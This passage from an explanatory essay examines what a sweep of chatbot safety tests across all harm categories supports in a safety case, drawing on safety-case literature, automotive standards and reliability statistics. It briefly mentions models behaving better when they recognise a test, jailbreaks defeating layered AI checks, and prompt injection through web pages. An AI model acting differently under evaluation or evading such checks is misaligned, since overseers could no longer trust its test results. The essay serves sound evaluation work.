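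Monthly updates and the authorities' own tests should limit the damage, provided that the new questions aren't just rewordings of the old ones. The pooled threshold would be easy to fix by requiring 90% on every risk as well as overall. Twenty questions per risk would then be too few, because a system that got 18 right could still have a true failure rate of up to about 28% on questions of that kind (a one-sided 95% limit). A rule could also set a minimum for each language and each known kind of attack, which would give developers a reason to train for those as well as for each topic.

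China may be heading towards a more standardised test. In July 2026, a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a new safety benchmark, according to BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The centre said existing frameworks don't meet complex safety needs, and it wants a standardised platform to help industry comply. If every developer faced the same questions, their scores would be comparable. But agencies that coach for the test would also have much more reason to get hold of the questions, so the centre would have to keep them secret and replace them often.

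## What full category coverage supports in a safety argument

Oil companies and railways used to demonstrate safety mostly by following prescribed rules, much as a chatbot developer might by passing a fixed test. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) explains how accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster changed that. Safety standards already existed, but the designers and operators had not shown that they had considered safety systematically. Regulators began to ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

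The argument starts with one broad claim and splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Kelly has reviewed safety cases that contain hundreds of pages of fault trees but hardly explain what the fault trees show. A safety case must also state the conditions of use. Kelly's example is a house brick, which nobody could call safe without knowing what people will do with it.

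Many safety cases work through a list of hazards. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, set out the pattern roughly like this:

- Claim: the system is acceptably safe to operate.
  - Assumption: the list of hazards is complete and correct.
  - Claim: hazard 1 is under control. Evidence: analysis and tests of hazard 1.
  - Claim: hazard 2 is under control. Evidence: analysis and tests of hazard 2.

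A category sweep seems to fit this pattern, with harm categories as the hazards and the results for each category as the evidence. But Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case must be about outcomes. They say a claim like "the system was tested with state-of-the-art techniques" isn't enough, because it describes a process. "We tested every category" has the same problem. They also assume the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

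### Where a sweep fits in the pattern

To show that a hazard is under control, a developer has to address its causes. In one of Kelly's examples, an industrial press might close when it shouldn't. The claim in the safety case is that, past a certain point in the cycle, this can happen only if a component fails. The evidence is a fault tree and tests directed at the hazard. Hawkins and colleagues generalise this into a rule that everything in a safety argument should have a direct role in the causal chain leading to a hazard.

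Testing the email assistant with a sweep of typed requests covers one of the four routes to a privacy leak. The results can support the claim that the assistant rarely discloses private data when a user plainly asks for it, which is only part of the claim that privacy leaks are under control.

A sweep provides no evidence that the list of hazards is complete, even if every result is clean. A strange response might happen to lead the testers to notice a harm they had left out.

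*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments for advanced AI into four types. A developer can argue that a system lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it behaves well even though it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind plans to use the first two types to address misuse.

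Refusals in a sweep are mostly evidence of good behaviour rather than inability, because a model may refuse to explain something it knows. For arguments from good behaviour, Clymer and colleagues call passing red-team tests "necessary but insufficient". Rare inputs that cause severe failures may not turn up in testing, and conditions after release may differ from those in the test.

A later example shows how much more a developer would have to argue. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, consider a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Three of the six authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. To argue that the safeguards keep the risk below a threshold, they need several supporting claims, including:

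- the assistant can't raise the risk above the threshold except through one specified pathway;
- the test requests represent what users would ask for along that pathway;
- the red team is more competent than typical novice attackers and has comparable resources;
- the model behaves in the test as it would in use.

The claim about a single pathway serves the same purpose as "all hazards are identified", and it rests on experts' assessment of what the model can do. The claim that the requests are representative also rests on expert judgement. So even a detailed safety case can depend on opinion where a sweep offers no evidence, though a reviewer can at least see where it relies on opinion.

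According to the 2025 paper, a representative set of requests is hard to build when there are many routes to harm. It suggests testing a harm that should be especially easy to get help with. If users can't get that help, they probably can't get help with anything else in the category. This works only if the same harms are easiest under every kind of attack. That is doubtful, because Maple and colleagues found that plain requests about weapons rarely succeeded, but attacks raised the rate of violating responses most for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons.

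Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that many AI safety cases start too late. They point out that aircraft engineers rely on design decisions that make a crash less likely and treat testing as one step among many, so they don't consider a plane safe just because it didn't crash in tests. In the paper's sample argument, each hazardous event needs controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Unlike a one-off sweep before release, the 2025 misuse example partly meets this objection, because its red team keeps looking for weaknesses after release and the developer has a month to correct any that would push the risk over the threshold.

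### Looking for reasons the argument could be wrong

John Goodenough, who helped prove the 1975 theorem about reliable and valid test criteria, later worked on how much confidence a safety argument deserves. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, recommend writing down every specific reason to doubt the argument, then trying to eliminate each one. They call these reasons defeaters and divide them into three types, which they illustrate with the argument "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety can fly":

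- A rebutting defeater contradicts the conclusion: Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: Tweety is really a bat.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but breaks the link to the conclusion: Tweety is a bird of a flying species, but too young to fly.

In their longer example, the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, and part of the evidence is a log with no user errors. But there may have been too few trials, the users may have been unusual, or the conditions may have been unlike those in a hospital. Each of these is an undercutting defeater, and all three also apply to a test that finds no failures in any harm category. In this approach, a passed test supports a claim only to the extent that it eliminates a particular doubt.

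Suppose a developer sweeps the email assistant and argues as follows:

1. The twelve harm categories include every serious harm the assistant could cause.
2. In each category, fewer than 1% of the responses to 1,000 plain requests were violating.
3. Therefore each harm is under control, and the assistant is safe enough to release.

The sweep eliminates one doubt, which is that plain requests for a listed harm often succeed. At least eight others remain.

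| Reason for doubt | Type | Evidence that would help remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A user has reported a serious privacy leak | Rebutting | An investigation showing that the report was mistaken, or a fix followed by new tests |
| The judge missed violating responses | Undermining | Human checks of a random sample of the responses it passed |
| The tested version isn't the one going on sale | Undermining | Records showing the same model, filters and settings |
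| The developer trained the model on the test prompts | Undercutting | Similar results on new prompts that the developer hasn't seen |
| The list leaves out a serious harm | Undercutting | A hazard analysis of this product and an open-ended search of real conversations |
| Harm can come about without a plain request | Undercutting | Tests of each known route, or a design change that closes it |
| Real users behave differently from the test prompts | Undercutting | Tests on a sample of real use |
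| The model behaves better when it recognises a test | Undercutting | Realistic simulations, checked against monitored use |

Some of this evidence can only weaken a doubt. For example, no search can prove that a list of harms is complete. Other doubts are easy to deal with. Requiring the user to confirm every recipient would make it much less likely that a contract goes to the wrong Anna, and testers could check directly that the assistant never sends anything without confirmation.

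Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified, here 1 out of 9. Like category coverage, this score depends on which doubts are listed. A developer could list ten weak doubts, eliminate them all and claim full confidence. Goodenough and colleagues therefore focus more on the doubts that remain, and accept that someone can always think of more.

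Writing down doubts can still uncover problems. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars and other products, reports that an assurance case of this kind revealed more than twenty problems it had previously missed. In one, programmers changed code after a review but didn't always publish new results from the automated checks, so the evidence could go out of date even if every test was done properly. The company had no comparison group, so another careful review might have found the same problems.

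### Unknown hazardous situations in driving

Car makers have a standard for one of the hardest doubts in the table, that harm may occur in a way nobody has thought to test. ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, which may happen because the specification is inadequate or the system performs too poorly for the situation.

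Suppose a car's camera mistakes a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a van for a real person, and the car brakes hard on a motorway. The hazard is unnecessary braking. In the standard's terms, the picture is a triggering condition, a feature of the situation that sets off the dangerous reaction. Engineers could list unnecessary braking as a hazard and test for it for months without encountering such a picture.

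The standard therefore separates the evaluation of known scenarios from the evaluation of unknown ones. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises the developers' goal as showing that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unsafe scenarios beyond those. For known scenarios, engineers can test the sensors, the planning software and the brakes, separately and together. For unknown scenarios, they can gather evidence from long drives on ordinary roads, where nobody has chosen the situations in advance.

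Both evaluations end with an estimate of the remaining risk, which contributes to the decision about release. Monitoring continues while people drive the car, so that engineers can add newly discovered hazards to the known scenarios.

A category sweep resembles a small part of the work on known scenarios. Even a complete sweep does none of the work on unknown ones, for which a chatbot developer could sample real conversations and estimate the chance of a new kind of failure. A low chance of meeting a failure in ordinary use is weaker reassurance for a chatbot than for a car, because attackers search for prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards, while ordinary drivers don't go looking for vans with confusing pictures.

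### How rare a failure testing can rule out

Random testing could in principle cover unknown situations too, because a large enough sample would include them at their natural rate. But for very rare failures, the sample would have to be impossibly large. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

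A common target for airliner systems is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this target, engineers would need to run it for about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without such a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to use statistical models that predict future reliability from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but these models still require too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that they won't all fail together. Calculating the combined reliability this way assumes that the versions fail independently, which is too hard to establish at such low failure rates.

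Independence matters for chatbots too, because developers often add a filter to catch the model's harmful answers. Suppose the model wrongly answers one harmful request in 1,000 and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If these mistakes are independent, a harmful answer gets through once in a million harmful requests. But if the filter misses a tenth of the model's harmful answers, the rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework also relies on several AI systems keeping one another in check, and they warn that a single jailbreak could defeat all of the systems.

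Testers can send prompts to a chatbot much faster than they can fly a plane. A well-equipped developer could run three million random prompts, and seeing no failures would put the failure rate for prompts of that kind below about one in a million. But if the judge wrongly flagged even 0.1% of the safe responses, people would have to check about 3,000 false alarms. For an agent whose tasks each take an hour, the same number of tests would take 3 million hours in realistic environments.

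Some safety targets are much harder to meet. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million. Clean responses, however many, cannot be converted into that probability without evidence about who would use the answers and what they could do with them. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest".

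### What a sweep supports

A sweep can still provide good evidence for narrower claims, as long as certain conditions hold.

| Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The system can fail in this particular way | A person has confirmed that the response is violating, and the testers recorded the prompt, version and settings |
| No harm on the list went without any test | The prompts match their labels, and the system could have caused the harm during the test |
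| The system refuses plain requests of this kind at about this rate | The prompts are a fair sample from a described collection, people have checked the judge, and the rate has a margin of error |
| The new version is no worse than the last one on these tests | Both versions had the same prompts, judge and settings, and the developer trained neither on the prompts |
| This is the baseline for measuring the effect of an attack | The attack test uses the same requests and the same judge |

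Testing every harm category is more conclusive when it finds a failure than when it finds none, because one confirmed failure is enough to show that a failure exists. Having a test for every harm doesn't mean that each test could have revealed the harm. For example, if the assistant had no private data during the test, a privacy prompt asking for some could not have revealed a leak.

A non-violating response isn't always a refusal, so a developer that wants to report a refusal rate has to count refusals separately.

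Comparing two versions works best prompt by prompt. Suppose both get the same 12,000 prompts. On 30 of them only the old version gives a violating response, and on 40 only the new version does. The new version has 10 more violating responses, but the standard error of that difference is about √(30 + 40) ≈ 8.4, so the increase could easily be chance. To support "no worse", the developer has to choose an acceptable margin in advance. Here the one-sided 95% upper limit is

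(10 + 1.645 × 8.4) ÷ 12,000 ≈ 0.2 percentage points

If the developer had chosen a margin of 0.5 points, the result would support the claim. The total could still hide a serious decline in one category, so each category needs its own comparison and margin.

The baseline gives meaning to results under attack. If 20% of a system's responses are violating under attack, the attack may have done most of the damage or almost none, depending on whether the baseline was 2% or 19%. Maple and colleagues call the difference the resilience gap:

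resilience gap = share of safe responses at baseline − share of safe responses under attack

They recommend reading it alongside tests of the system's capability, because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe" and would have a perfect baseline and a resilience gap of zero.

### What a sweep does not support

Even a perfect sweep doesn't support any of these claims:

- The system has no failures.
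- The system resists routes that nobody tested.
- The system causes harm at a known rate in use.
- The system is safe as an agent.

A test that finds no failures in any category only limits how common failures can be among similar requests. Maple and colleagues point out that two systems with similar baseline scores can differ greatly in how easily attackers get around their safeguards.

To estimate harm in use, a developer has to know what people do outside the test. The 2025 misuse example measures how long red-teamers need to get round the safeguards, then estimates how many attackers would persist that long. Suppose 100 people a year attempt some serious harm, and each would need 100 hours of work with an unrestricted assistant. Getting round the safeguards adds 200 hours. If 40 people would persist for 100 hours but only 5 for 300 hours, and everyone who persists succeeds, the safeguards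 reduce the number of successes from 40 to 5. A sweep measures neither the extra hours nor anyone's persistence. The paper's model also subtracts the harm that would have happened without the assistant, and its inputs are highly uncertain, as the paper acknowledges. Even so, it shows what kind of information a developer needs to get from a refusal rate to a rate of harm.

Seth and Sankarapu give four reasons why behavioural tests are especially weak evidence about agents. Small mistakes can build up over a long task, and tools give an agent more ways to act. When several agents work together, it may be hard to determine which one caused the harm. Agents may also recognise that they are being tested. A sweep of single typed requests avoids the first three problems only because it doesn't test long tasks, tool use or agents working together.

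### The case for running sweeps anyway

No finite test covers the whole failure space, so someone who runs these tests could fairly object that every method would fail a standard that requires it. A sweep of all the harm categories is easy enough to repeat after every update, and a shared list of categories lets people compare systems. A developer would also struggle to argue that a chatbot is safe without knowing whether it helps people who openly ask for something harmful.

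These are good reasons to run a sweep. A high failure rate on plain requests may be enough to stop a release, and testers should find that out before paying for expert attackers. The objection is also right that nobody should expect a test to cover everything, but tests differ in which doubts they can remove. Doubling a clean sweep from 1,000 to 2,000 prompts per category would lower the upper limit on each category's failure rate from about 0.3% to 0.15%, but it would not reduce doubts about other routes to failure. The developer might learn more from a few dozen tests with instructions hidden in web pages.

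A developer can also rely less on testing by removing hazards, which Feakins and colleagues describe as the first line of defence in safety engineering. If the email assistant has no access to a user's medical records, it can't send them to anyone, however an attacker words the request. The developer still has to verify the access restrictions, but testers don't have to anticipate every possible prompt.

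### Rewriting the claim

Suppose the developer of the email assistant wants to announce that it was "tested across all harm categories and found safe". "All" needs the name of a list, "tested" needs a description of the prompts and settings, and "safe" has to become a result. Imagine that the judge flagged 48 of 12,000 responses. People then checked a random 600 of the responses it had passed and found no violations. With 95% confidence, the judge missed at most about 0.5% of the responses it passed, or roughly 60. Even if all 48 flags were correct, that makes at most about 108 violating responses, or 0.9%. The developer could then write:

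> We sent the version now on sale 12,000 plain requests in English, 1,000 for each of the twelve harm categories in AILuminate 1.4, with no tools connected. We estimate that at most 0.9% of its responses broke the AILuminate safety standard. We did not test attacks, long conversations, other languages or the assistant's handling of email. This result does not show how often the assistant will cause harm in use.
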